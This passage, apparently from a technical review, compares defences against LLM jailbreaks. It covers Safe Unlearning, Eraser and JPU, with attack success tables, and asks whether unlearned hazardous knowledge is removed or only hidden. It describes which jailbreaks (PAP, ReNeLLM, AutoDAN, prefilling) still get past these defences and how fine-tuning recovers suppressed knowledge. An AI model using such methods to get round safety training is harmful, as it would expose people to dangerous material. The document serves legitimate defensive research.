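Eraser came before Safe Unlearning, and Lu and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with thorough safety training. Their attacks included PAP, which uses a language model to rewrite a harmful request as a persuasive appeal, and they counted the most harmful of five answers. PAP succeeded on 67.3% of AdvBench questions before Eraser and 8.8% after. On AdvExtent, a set of 417 reworded requests on AdvBench topics, its success rate fell from 77.0% to 8.2%. So an attack that rewrites the question doesn't always defeat unlearning, though these tests only covered new wordings of requests on topics in the forget set.

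The same experiment compared unlearning with adversarial training. Lu and colleagues trained one model to refuse jailbreak prompts that had worked in three other attacks. This model did about as well as Eraser against two of those attacks and slightly better against the third. Against PAP, which neither model had been trained on, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 13.7% with adversarial training and 8.8% with Eraser. On AdvExtent, it was 18.0% with adversarial training and 8.2% with Eraser. Unlearning worked better against the new attack, as its supporters would predict, but adversarial training also stopped most of it.

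A second kind of adversarial training was much less effective. PAP still succeeded on 56.0% of AdvBench questions. This method trains the model against small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, so it needs no examples of real jailbreaks.

In the SafeLLM paper, Li and colleagues tested Safe Unlearning on Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-J, an older open model. They reported that jailbreak success rates fell from 72–90% to 6.7–7.4%. This appears to be a close replication, by another team, of the original result. The results also contradict the paper's claim that SafeLLM always has the lowest rate. On Llama 2 with StrongREJECT questions, the rate was 6.9% with Safe Unlearning and 7.9% with SafeLLM.

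Here too, however, the Llama 2 figures in Li and colleagues' SafeLLM paper match published results for Mistral, so they are hard to accept as new measurements. On GPTFuzzer questions, the paper gives attack success rates of 78.3% for the undefended model, 34.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 12.7% after DPO. Zhang and colleagues had already published the same three numbers for Mistral on WildAttack questions. They had also measured 38.0% for undefended Llama 2 on GPTFuzzer, about half the SafeLLM figure. Whatever the explanation, the SafeLLM results shouldn't count as independent confirmation until someone reproduces them.

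That leaves JPU, which Wang and colleagues presented in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. They applied Safe Unlearning to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and got these attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama 2, undefended | Llama 2, Safe Unlearning | Llama 3, undefended | Llama 3, Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 3.27% | 0.58% | 3.08% | 0.58% |
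| GCG | 11.54% | 4.42% | 9.04% | 3.27% |
| AutoDAN | 20.77% | 6.92% | 18.65% | 7.12% |
| Changed sampling settings | 19.00% | 8.00% | 17.00% | 7.00% |
| MIX-JAIL | 21.15% | 13.45% | 16.43% | 15.65% |

The first three rows use AdvBench questions, and the fourth uses a separate set, MaliciousInstruct. In those four rows, Safe Unlearning removed 58% to 82% of the successful attacks. On MIX-JAIL, the mixture of about 70,000 requests described earlier, it removed 36% for Llama 2 and 5% for Llama 3.

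On MIX-JAIL, refusal training did about as well as Safe Unlearning, with attack success rates of 15.20% on Llama 2 and 15.10% on Llama 3. Unlearning had beaten refusal training by a wide margin in the 2024 tests, but Zhang and colleagues had used only plain questions for refusal training. Wang and colleagues used a form of refusal training that looks for prompts the model is vulnerable to and trains on them. Their result therefore compares unlearning with adversarial training and doesn't contradict the earlier one.

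### Why the results differ so much

The choice of attacks probably explains much of the gap. Every row of JPU's table comes from the same team and models, and presumably the same trained weights, but the benefit almost disappears when MIX-JAIL replaces the single attacks. Unfamiliar questions can't be the reason, because MIX-JAIL takes its 50 questions from AdvBench, the collection that Safe Unlearning trained on in 2024.

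ReNeLLM may affect MIX-JAIL results more than the other attacks in the set. It rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, and it supplies about a third of the prompts. Wang and colleagues report that ReNeLLM succeeded 12.51% of the time against JPU, their own defence, while GPTFuzzer's prompts succeeded 0.08% of the time. Given the number of prompts in each group, ReNeLLM would account for about 4 percentage points of the 4.44% overall success rate against JPU.

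Something similar could have happened with Safe Unlearning. If all the successes against Llama 3 came from ReNeLLM, that attack's success rate would have been about 51% before unlearning and 49% after. The MIX-JAIL figure would then average one attack that Safe Unlearning doesn't stop with several that Llama 3 already resisted. This guess fits the method's weaker results against PAIR and DRA, and a breakdown of the 15.65% by attack would test it.

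The starting models also differ. Vicuna and the older Mistral had weak safety training, and fine-tuning on harmless data may have weakened the 2025 baselines. Most jailbreaks that work on such models may be easy to stop. Meta's safety training had already stopped the easy ones on Llama 2 and Llama 3, so only harder ones remained. That must make the fall smaller in percentage points, and could make it smaller in proportion too. But it can't be the whole explanation, because AutoDAN started from similar success rates to MIX-JAIL and still lost about two-thirds of its successes.

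Differences in scoring are easier to demonstrate. AIM is a fixed role-play prompt, so two teams that use it on the same questions and the same model send the same text. On undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat with AdvBench questions, Lu and colleagues measured a success rate of 19.61%, and Wang and colleagues 3.27%. The sixfold difference must come from the judge or from settings such as the system prompt and sampling. Lu's team counted an attack as successful if GPT-3.5 scored the answer above 2 out of 5 for harmfulness. Wang's team say they followed the CKU paper.

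A judge that wrongly flags some kinds of harmless answer could also create a minimum attack success rate that no defence gets below. On Llama 3, all six defences in the JPU paper had MIX-JAIL rates between 12.20% and 15.90%, compared with 16.43% for the undefended model. Even Circuit Breaker only lowered the rate to 14.80%. Either very different defences fail on largely the same prompts, or many of the flagged answers are harmless. Rates on Llama 2 went as low as 4.44%, so a minimum created by the judge would have to come from something specific to Llama 3's answers. Reading a hundred of the flagged answers would probably show which explanation is right.

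Wang and colleagues may also have trained a weaker version of Safe Unlearning than its inventors did. Their results for Eraser give some reason to suspect that they tested weaker versions of the rival methods in general. With the AIM prompt and AdvExtent questions, Lu and colleagues reported that Eraser cut Llama 2's attack success rate from 23.74% to 0.47%. In JPU's table, Eraser cut it from 10.79% to 8.15%. A stricter or more lenient judge might explain the different starting rates, but is unlikely to explain why Eraser removed 98% of the successes in one test and only 24% in the other.

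Safe Unlearning raised refusals of safe questions by more than 25 points when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, but only from 3.20% to 5.44% when Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3. Gentler training by Wang's team would explain both the smaller rise in refusals and the weaker protection. The appendix to the JPU paper lists JPU's training settings but describes the rival methods only in outline, so readers can't check how hard Wang's team trained them. Measuring perplexity on harmful answers would be a quick test of training strength, since it rose by many orders of magnitude in every successful run that Zhang's team reported.

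XSTest has 250 safe questions, so the share a model refuses should be a multiple of 0.4%. The refusal rates for the undefended models and JPU fit this, but Safe Unlearning's 5.44% doesn't. It may be an average of several runs or based on a different number of questions.

Both papers also come from people promoting their own method. Researchers usually spend longer tuning their own method than a rival's, without any intent to mislead. Wang and colleagues chose JPU's main settings with a search on validation data. They also trained it on a small random selection of the 50 questions in MIX-JAIL, with mostly the same kinds of attack. Safe Unlearning had no such help, so the comparison on that test was uneven. Zhang and colleagues may also have tuned their own method more than RMU, which they found weaker in their tests.

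Unequal tuning affects the ranking of the methods more than the basic conflict between the results. Safe Unlearning reduced attack success only from 16.43% to 15.65%, and that small drop doesn't depend on how well JPU performed. The most likely explanation is a combination of harder attacks, a weaker version of the training, and models that had fewer easy failures to correct. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

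An experiment to separate these explanations would be fairly easy to run, because Zhang and colleagues have released their code and one training run takes about two hours on a few processors. A third group that has not proposed a defence could train Llama 3 with that code, confirm from the perplexity that unlearning had taken place, and run both teams' attacks on the trained model. Scoring every answer with both judges would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring. If the MIX-JAIL rate stayed near 16% and a sample of the flagged answers proved harmful, the case for Safe Unlearning on well-trained models would be much weaker.

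### Larger, reasoning and deployed models

The largest model in any of these tests has 32 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. As of October 2026, no published jailbreak test of Safe Unlearning appears to have used a substantially larger model, a reasoning model, or a commercial chatbot.

A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, so it might reach harmful instructions through a series of ordinary-looking steps that the forget set didn't cover. An evaluator would need to score the working as well as the final answer, since a model could set out the whole method and then refuse at the end.

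Companies often put filters around the models in commercial chatbots, so an attack that gets a harmful answer from the model may still fail because a filter blocks the answer. A company needs to know how many attacks unlearning stops that its filters would have missed, and it can only find out by testing the whole system with and without the unlearned model.

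## Why unlearning some harmful answers suppresses others

Zhang and colleagues trained their models to unlearn answers to at most 100 harmful questions, and the models then stopped answering many others, which is called the ripple effect. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot unlearns the endings of 100 detective novels and afterwards won't reveal the ending of another one either. Perhaps the chatbot stores all the endings in much the same place, so erasing some damages the rest. Or perhaps it has learned not to give endings away but still stores them all.

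### Which words become unlikely

To see what had changed, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of single tokens before and after unlearning. These examples come from Vicuna in the 2024 version:

| Words in the answer | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on blending in | Stealing from a charity (forget set) | 0.037 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Advice on blending in | Robbing someone at a cash machine (unseen) | 0.941 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
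| "Here are a few…" | Poisoning food (forget set) | 0.322 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| "Here are a few…" | Throwing a friend's phone in a river (unseen) | 0.420 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Here are a few…" | Odd Christmas traditions (harmless) | 0.950 | 0.934 |
| "suffering" | Ways to celebrate others' suffering (unseen) | 0.998 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Unlearning some harmful answers suppresses others partly because they share content. Thieves and robbers both need to avoid notice, so a model that unlearns this advice for one crime may stop giving it for the other. Unlearning also suppresses the opening phrases that harmful answers share, but only when the question is harmful. After unlearning, Vicuna still begins its answer about Christmas with "Here are a few".

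Shared steps don't fully explain the effect, because unlearning also suppresses steps that did not appear in training. Before unlearning, Vicuna gave more than 99% of the tokens in an answer about sneaking into a cinema a probability above 0.001. Afterwards, nearly every trick in the answer was improbable, including using a fake ID, which had appeared in training, and carrying a fake camera, which had not. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers to all 100 GPTFuzzer questions by hand and found the same pattern in Vicuna and Mistral, to slightly different degrees.

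The table's last row is hard to explain as lost knowledge. The question contains the word "suffering", and the answer starts by repeating the question, so Vicuna only had to copy the word from the prompt. After unlearning, it almost never did. Training must therefore have suppressed the word in that context.

### What the perplexity figures mean

Perplexity measures the same effect over whole answers. In the 2025 tests, it rose from 1.71 to 589,000 on harmful answers to unseen questions. The inverse of each figure is the typical token's probability, which went from

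$$\frac{1}{1.71}\approx 0.58 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{589{,}000}\approx 0.0000017$$

For the smallest Qwen model, perplexity rose from 2.00 to 2.6 × 10¹⁴. Refusal training alone left it at 2.01, so the unlearning term caused nearly all of the rise.

A rise this large can't come from the opening of the answer alone. Suppose training had changed only the first five tokens of a 300-token answer, giving each a probability of one in a million. The perplexity would then have been

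$$1.71^{295/300}\times(10^{6})^{5/300}\approx 2.1$$

For perplexity to reach 589,000, training must have made tokens unlikely through much of the answer, though not necessarily every token. The perplexity would be the same if half the tokens kept their old probability and the other half fell to about five in a trillion, and several tokens in the table fell about that far. The unlikely tokens beyond the opening probably explain why prefilling, which supplies the opening for the model, failed on every unseen question.

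The text is therefore no longer likely, but this doesn't establish that the information is gone, partly because perplexity measures the likelihood of particular texts. In these tests, the texts came from another, uncensored model. Even before unlearning, the model's chance of writing a given 100-token answer word for word was about (1/1.71)¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5 in 10²⁴. It still gave harmful answers, because the same information can be worded in countless ways. A low probability for one wording, or for five, doesn't show how likely the others are.

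The size of the figure also suggests that the unlearned model doesn't merely lack the knowledge. A model that picked tokens completely at random from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 would have a perplexity of about 128,000, and Mistral's vocabulary is smaller. The unlearned model's perplexity was 589,000, which is worse than random guessing. A model that had never read about explosives would do far better, since most of the words in any set of instructions are ordinary English. To do worse than chance, a model has to expect some other text with great confidence, such as a refusal. The information might be gone as well, but perplexity can't show whether it is.

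### Theft instructions contain no facts about explosives

One possible explanation is that harmful answers share a way of responding, which is to set out steps towards a harmful end, and that training suppresses it wherever the model detects a request for such steps. Deleting facts can't by itself explain how unlearning answers about theft could also make a model unlikely to explain the chemistry of a bomb. A plan for stealing from a charity may mention disguises, forged papers and a quick getaway. If unlearning deleted only the facts in that plan, bomb-making instructions might lose a line about not attracting attention but would keep the chemistry.

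The results on related harmless questions fit the rival explanation. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write each question to draw on knowledge similar to that in a harmful answer. For example, it wrote a question about the uses of GPS based on a plan to smuggle goods into a prison by drone, and a question about a fertiliser based on a bomb recipe. After unlearning, Llama 3.1 and Mistral still gave useful answers to 97% and 99% of these questions, so they generally kept the facts mentioned in the forget set.

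These questions are easy, though, and the facts they test appear throughout the pre-training data. None of the examples covers what makes a recipe dangerous, such as the quantities and the order of the steps, so a model could answer every question and still have forgotten the recipe. The test rules out only a crude kind of deletion, in which the model forgets everything the harmful answers mentioned.

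Zhang and colleagues can reply that they define harmful knowledge broadly, as everything a harmful response requires. This includes knowing how to combine ordinary chemical facts into a recipe. Arguably, it also includes the tendency to begin "Here are a few methods" when someone asks how to poison food. Unlearning could then remove harmful knowledge without removing any facts of chemistry. The definition is consistent, but it takes away their best argument, that no prompt can extract information that isn't there. If unlearning removed only a tendency to answer, the facts would still be in the model, and another prompt might bring the tendency back.

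Unlearning some harmful answers may also suppress others because they share real content. Disguises and false papers turn up in plans for robbery, smuggling and fraud, so a model that can't supply them will give worse answers about all three. This explains the effect well for crimes that resemble each other, but not for a subject as different as explosives. Distant subjects need a further explanation, perhaps that the model keeps instructions for different crimes in overlapping weights, so that changing one set damages another.

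Safe Unlearning's failures are consistent with both explanations. An article playing down a genocide shares no steps with a robbery and reads like any other persuasive essay, so under either explanation, unlearning answers about robbery would do little to suppress it. The failures do count against the simpler view that the model learned to recognise and refuse every kind of harm.

### What the clusters show

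As evidence, Zhang and colleagues offered two-dimensional plots in which harmful answers clustered together, harmless answers formed a separate group, and jailbreak requests were scattered. To make the plots, they took the hidden state from the model's last layer at the last token of each text, processing answers without their questions. They then used t-SNE, an algorithm that maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together.

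Plots of this kind can make groups look much more distinct than they are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that barely separated data can produce the same plot as well-separated data. The reason is that t-SNE's result doesn't change when the same constant is added to every squared distance between points. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which for one point is

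$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is the average distance to other points in its own cluster and b the average distance to points in the nearest other cluster. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 4 apart, so that s = 0.75. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance turns 1 and 4 into about 31.64 and 31.87. The score drops to 0.007, which means almost no separation, and t-SNE can still draw the same two neat clusters.

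The order of the distances stays the same in this example, so the plots are still some evidence that harmful answers are nearer to one another than to harmless ones. The ripple effect depends on how much nearer they are, which a silhouette score computed on the original hidden states would measure better. The comparison also needs different examples, because the harmless answers in the plots responded to harmless questions, so the groups could differ in subject or phrasing as much as in harm. Harmless answers about explosives would help to separate these possibilities.

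The choice of token also matters. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the hidden states of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that chat software adds after it. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. After the formatting tokens, they grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse. If the plots of questions used this later position, the scatter under jailbreak prompts may partly reflect what the model was about to write, and the model may still have represented the requests as harmful.

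Zhao and colleagues also tested the distinction by changing the model's hidden states. They gave the model harmless instructions and asked whether each could cause harm. Shifting the states in the direction associated with harmfulness moved the model towards answering yes, while shifting them in the direction associated with refusal tended to leave the answer at no. They also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal.

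That suggests how the ripple effect could work. If unlearning ties low probabilities to the harmfulness signal, the suppression would carry over to new questions and to any disguise that leaves the signal in place, while "Here are a few" would remain likely in answers about Christmas. The harmfulness directions differed more between risk categories than the refusal directions did, so suppression that worked this way should spread less well to distant categories. Safe Unlearning did do worse on some AIR-Bench categories. This explanation is only a guess, since Zhao and colleagues didn't study unlearned models.

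### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

Better evidence for the rival explanation comes from an experiment that removed weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. They then gave each weight W a score:

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{question})$$

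Setting a weight W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W), so a strongly negative I(W) marks a weight that helps the model produce the harmful answer. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This affected between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

Pruning sharply reduced harmful answers under a range of jailbreaks. General performance held up fairly well, with the largest loss in following instructions. The pruned models refused more requests, including some harmless ones for financial advice, but refusals don't explain the whole reduction. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of harmful answers.

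The effect also spread between subjects. Removing weights chosen using only answers about malware reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues excluded training examples that belonged to both the subject they pruned and the one they tested. Facts about malware don't help a model write hate speech, so the two kinds of answer must share something other than facts.

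The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, and fine-tuning the models on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The same pruning technique failed when Orgad and colleagues tried it on factual knowledge, which they couldn't separate from the model's other abilities. These results suggest that a model can lose much of its ability to write harmful answers while keeping most of the knowledge needed to write them.

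It is unknown whether Safe Unlearning acts on the same weights. Orgad and colleagues directly removed a tiny set of weights, whereas Safe Unlearning doesn't target particular ones. They claim only that the weights they removed are necessary for harmful answers. Those weights aren't the whole mechanism, and a model that keeps only them stops working altogether.

A further difficulty is that the separation depended on safety training. OLMo 3, an open model, has published checkpoints from each stage of training, which show how the separation developed. Harmful answers could be impaired, beyond making the model refuse more often, only from the stage at which the developers trained it to prefer safe answers. A Mistral chat model without explicit safety training showed no separation once refusal was disabled. Yet the effect of Safe Unlearning spread very well to other harmful answers in Mistral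 and Vicuna, which both started with weak safety training. Unlearning may create its own shared control over harmful answers in such models, or the effect may spread more through the steps and phrases that those answers share.

### How successful jailbreaks get round it

If harmful answers depend on shared weights, suppressing those weights should stop most jailbreaks. The parameter analysis in the JPU paper suggests why some still succeed. Successful jailbreaks against a model trained with Eraser relied mostly on middle-layer parameters that mattered little for plain harmful questions. Wang and colleagues call these parameters non-erased because they assume that unlearning erased the parameters that matter for plain questions. Their measure of importance resembles the score that Orgad and colleagues used.

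A second method, inter-layer gradient integration, traced contributions from one feed-forward layer to the next. The paths for jailbreaks and plain questions converged towards the final layers. This is consistent with the idea that different prompts take different paths to a common last stage, and that unlearning has blocked only some of those paths.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with JPU give the picture some support, because they changed parameters and measured the result. Across three kinds of attack, the average success rate was 23.05% when they updated only layers 0 to 10, 13.08% for layers 11 to 20, 10.78% for the last four layers, and 6.54% for the middle layers through to the end. When they updated the same number of parameters at random, attacks succeeded nearly as often as against the undefended model. The choice of parameters therefore matters for JPU, but this doesn't establish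 why attacks got past Eraser.

The label "non-erased" is uncertain because the analysis doesn't measure which weights Eraser changed, and Wang and colleagues class Eraser among the methods that update all parameters. A weight could have changed substantially during unlearning and still count as non-erased because it matters little for plain questions. An unlearned model also normally refuses those questions, so the parameters that matter most for them may be the ones that produce refusals. If so, the small overlap partly reflects the difference between refusing and answering.

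The parameter scores are also approximations, because they estimate the effect of changing one weight at a time and can miss weights that compensate for each other. Wang and colleagues plotted the overlaps as curves but did not give the numbers in the text. They examined a model trained with Eraser, which is designed to produce a much smaller fall in probability than Safe Unlearning produced.

Failed jailbreaks would make a useful control. If they relied on the same middle-layer parameters as the successful ones, that reliance couldn't explain why the successful ones worked. Running the comparison on a model trained with Safe Unlearning would also show whether the finding applies to the method with the strongest ripple effect.

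## Testing whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

A low attack success rate doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed, so an evaluator has to try to extract it by other means. If any of them works, the knowledge was still in the model. If they all fail, the case for removal is stronger, though another method might still work.

The easiest checks only require sending text to the model, while more thorough ones require access to its weights because the evaluator examines the model's hidden states or trains it further.

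### Asking for the facts neutrally

The simplest check is to ask for the same information without the harmful purpose. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot has unlearned the ending of a novel and no longer answers "Who did it?" An evaluator could ask which characters could not appear in a sequel, and why. If the chatbot replies that the gardener is in prison for the crime, it still stores the ending.

With a real model, the evaluator would pick facts that the original model stated correctly, ask both the original and the unlearned version for them in an ordinary context such as a university course, and compare the scores. This check especially suits Safe Unlearning, because its suppression seems to depend on the model detecting a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues' models passed a mild version of this check, but the related questions it used left out the details that make instructions dangerous.

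Testing those details is awkward because a specialist has to write the questions, and a complete set with its answer key would amount to the harmful instructions. Researchers therefore mostly test knowledge close to the dangerous material.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

The usual test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question is fairly harmless on its own. One is about which viral vector delivers genes efficiently to both dividing and non-dividing cells, which also matters to people who work on gene therapy.

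A model that knows nothing can still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest evenly, its accuracy a will be

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = \frac{a-0.25}{0.75}$$

An accuracy of 40% therefore corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers. Chance also makes the score vary. On 1,000 questions, a model that only guessed would usually score between about 22% and 28%.

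The correction assumes that the wrong options look as plausible as the right one, and in WMDP they often don't. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. The correction would turn that score into 28% known, although the rule requires no knowledge of biology. They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. In one, they kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. In the other, they removed the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

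A score near 25% can mislead too, because a model may fail to pick the right letter for reasons other than ignorance. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in October 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama 3, including RMU, which scrambles the hidden states for harmful text, and negative preference optimization (NPO), the source of Safe Unlearning's loss term for harmful responses. In one example, the RMU and NPO models both chose D when the answer was B. When asked to answer in their own words, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote an ungrammatical fragment. NPO had pushed the scores of all four letters down to similar low values, so the NPO model's choice of letter revealed very little about what it knew.

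Fan and colleagues also had a separate language model check whether each free-form answer contained the correct one. The original model's answers did 70% of the time. After unlearning, this fell to 2% for NPO, 16% for RMU, 18% for Circuit Breaker, 24% for DPO and 38% for ELM, a method that trains the model to write about the subject as a novice would. NPO and RMU had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, 28% and 27%. The RMU model could therefore still give some correct answers in its own words, even though its multiple-choice accuracy was close to guessing.

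These figures can't be compared with the attack success rates reported for Safe Unlearning. A correct letter shows that the model can recognise a fact among four options. To give a harmful free-text answer, the model has to agree to help and produce a plan without options to choose from, and the judge usually doesn't check whether the plan would work. A chat model with good safety training may refuse every request for a weapon and still do well on WMDP, because the questions give it no reason to refuse. It could, for example, have an accuracy of 60% on WMDP and an attack success rate of 8%. Another model could fail WMDP completely and still write a convincing threat.

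### Applying jailbreaks to the questions

If a jailbreak prompt that doesn't supply the answers raises an unlearned model's accuracy well above chance, the model must have kept some of them. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya ran this test with five unlearning methods on two open models in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2027, first released in August 2026). They used an improved version of GCG, which needs access to the model's weights, and two attacks that need only a conversation. They also tried PAIR but dropped it because its rewritten prompts kept giving the model hints about the answer.

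The table shows some of their results on the biology questions. The two columns for the share known are corrected for guessing, and MMLU is the general knowledge test described earlier.

| Model and method | Asked directly | Strongest attack | Share known, asked directly | Share known, under attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69.1% | not tested | 59% | not tested | 60.1% |
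| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 4% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 11% | 32% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 6% | 39% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 1% | 47% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.9% | not tested | 55% | not tested | 58.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 9% | 15% | 57.6% |
| Zephyr 7B, ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 2% | 39% | 52.8% |

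The most striking result came from a model unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. The model did hardly better than guessing when asked directly, but it regained about four-fifths of its lost accuracy under attack. One short string could not hold the answers to more than a thousand questions, so if the attack used the same string for all of them, most of that knowledge must have been in the model all along. If the attack tailored a string to each question, the result would be weaker evidence that the knowledge remained, because each string could steer the model towards a particular answer letter.

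The SimNPO results also show how misleading a chance score can be. In five other conditions, including both conversational attacks, this model scored exactly 24.67%. It was probably giving the same letter every time, since real guesses would produce slightly different scores from one run to the next. An evaluator who ran only those five tests would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

RMU held up much better, but on Llama 3 it did so at great cost. MMLU fell by 20 points. Diamant and colleagues had also written 100 harmless biology questions close to the WMDP topics, and accuracy on these fell from 100% to 26%, which is about what guessing gives. A model that has lost the surrounding biology as well will naturally resist an attempt to extract the dangerous part. On Zephyr, RMU left MMLU almost unchanged, yet accuracy on the neighbouring questions still dropped from 98% to 47%. (The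 original models' near-perfect scores suggest that these questions are easier than the expert level intended for them, and no human specialist checked the biology set.)

Fan and colleagues reached the opposite ranking, with NPO and its relatives generally resisting jailbreaks better than RMU and Circuit Breaker. Differences in how hard each team trained each method may explain part of the conflict. Fan's RMU model reached chance on WMDP and kept an MMLU score of 60%, whereas NPO lowered the MMLU score to 46%. So in both studies, the method that looked most robust on Llama 3 had also done a lot of damage to the model, and Fan and colleagues suggest that NPO's resistance may come from the model's reduced ability to write. Claims that a method resists extraction are hard to assess without scores for harmless knowledge.

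Attackers without access to the weights did much worse, except against ELM on Zephyr. The two conversational attacks left every Llama 3 model between 24.7% and 25.9% on biology. But a conversation of several turns raised the accuracy of ELM on Zephyr from 26.6% to 54.1%. Putting ordinary school and college biology questions and their answers before each test question raised it to 55.8%, so someone using that model for homework could have restored most of the knowledge unintentionally.

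The original models scored only 44.4% and 41.8% on the cybersecurity questions, so attacks had less knowledge to recover. The Llama 3 model trained with NPO had the highest accuracy under attack, at 41.7%.

These results are broadly consistent with Łucki and colleagues' conclusion, reported in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that unlearning methods mostly hid hazardous knowledge rather than removing it.

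### Looking at the hidden states

Someone with the weights can look for the information inside the model instead of relying on its answers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. An evaluator could train a probe to tell true statements from false ones about some of the unlearned facts, then test it on the rest. If the probe does much better on the unlearned model than on one that never learned the subject, the hidden states still carry the information. If it fails, the information may still be in another layer, or in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

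Many probes test whether a text is harmful, rather than whether the model still has the harmful knowledge. Such a probe can work perfectly on a model that knows nothing about weapons except that they are dangerous.

A probe also stops being a fair test once it is used in training. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, trained a probe to separate the hidden states of harmful and harmless text, including states they had shifted to mislead it. They then froze the probe and trained the language model until its hidden states for harmful text fell on the harmless side. Their method, PRISM, is meant to make jailbreaks harder by increasing the distance they must move the hidden states. In a test on book text, the median distance to a probe's dividing line grew by 24.9%. This confirms that training moved the hidden states as intended, but a model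 can represent a text differently and still retain its content.

PRISM's jailbreak results suggest that much of the harmful material was still within reach. Yan and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 7B and tested the model on hazardous biology. AutoDAN succeeded 17.8% of the time before unlearning and never afterwards. The model also refused every XSTest question they put to it, up from 87.8%, so its resistance to AutoDAN may be part of a general habit of refusing. When they wrote the first 15 or 20 tokens of the reply themselves, the success rate was still 29.3% or 27.9%, down from 38.2% and 38.6%. A model that refuses nearly everything, but continues a harmful answer more than a quarter of the time once someone has begun it, has mainly learned to refuse. (The judge rated harm, not correctness.)

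### Fine-tuning the model and measuring what comes back

Relearning is the recovery of unlearned material after a little further training, and it is the hardest of these tests to pass. In their standard test, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on part of the forget set for 100 steps of four examples each. Separately, they fine-tuned it for 250 steps on data that had nothing to do with biology. These are the WMDP accuracies for Qwen2.5 14B, where lower means that less came back:

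| Further change to the model | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | 69% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning on school mathematics | 60% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning to label film reviews as positive or negative | 53% | 36% |
| Fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 70% | 35% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 36% | 29% |

Fine-tuning on the forget set raised accuracy, corrected for guessing, from 15% to 59% for NPO and from 9% to 72% for RMU. Fan and colleagues don't list a score for the original Qwen model alongside these, so the figures don't show whether recovery was complete.

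If a model's score rises after training on the forget set, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught the answers afresh. New learning is a real possibility with WMDP because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, the biology forget set includes papers that the benchmark's creators used to write the questions. One way to tell which happened is to fine-tune on some of the unlearned facts and test only on others that don't follow from them.

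The unrelated data gives cleaner evidence. Training a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another can't teach it virology, yet this training raised the NPO model's accuracy from 36% to 70%. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, and NPO had only disrupted the model's ability to use it. The NPO model's mathematics score had also fallen to zero, compared with 90% for the RMU model, which is consistent with NPO having broken something general that ordinary training could repair.

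A WMDP score can rise without any gain in knowledge, since fine-tuning may teach the model to use shortcuts in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues saw this when they trained models on deliberately false biology and the scores often went up. But the best-known shortcut, picking the longest option, scores only 46%, so a shortcut would have to work much better than that to explain a score of 70%.

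RMU was more robust than the other method against unrelated fine-tuning but less robust against relearning. Fan and colleagues found roughly the same pattern on Llama 3 across the wider families of methods. They also found that resistance to jailbreaks was more closely associated with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Jailbreak tests alone therefore give a developer some idea of how the model would hold up against relearning, but very little idea of how a customer's unrelated fine-tuning would affect it.

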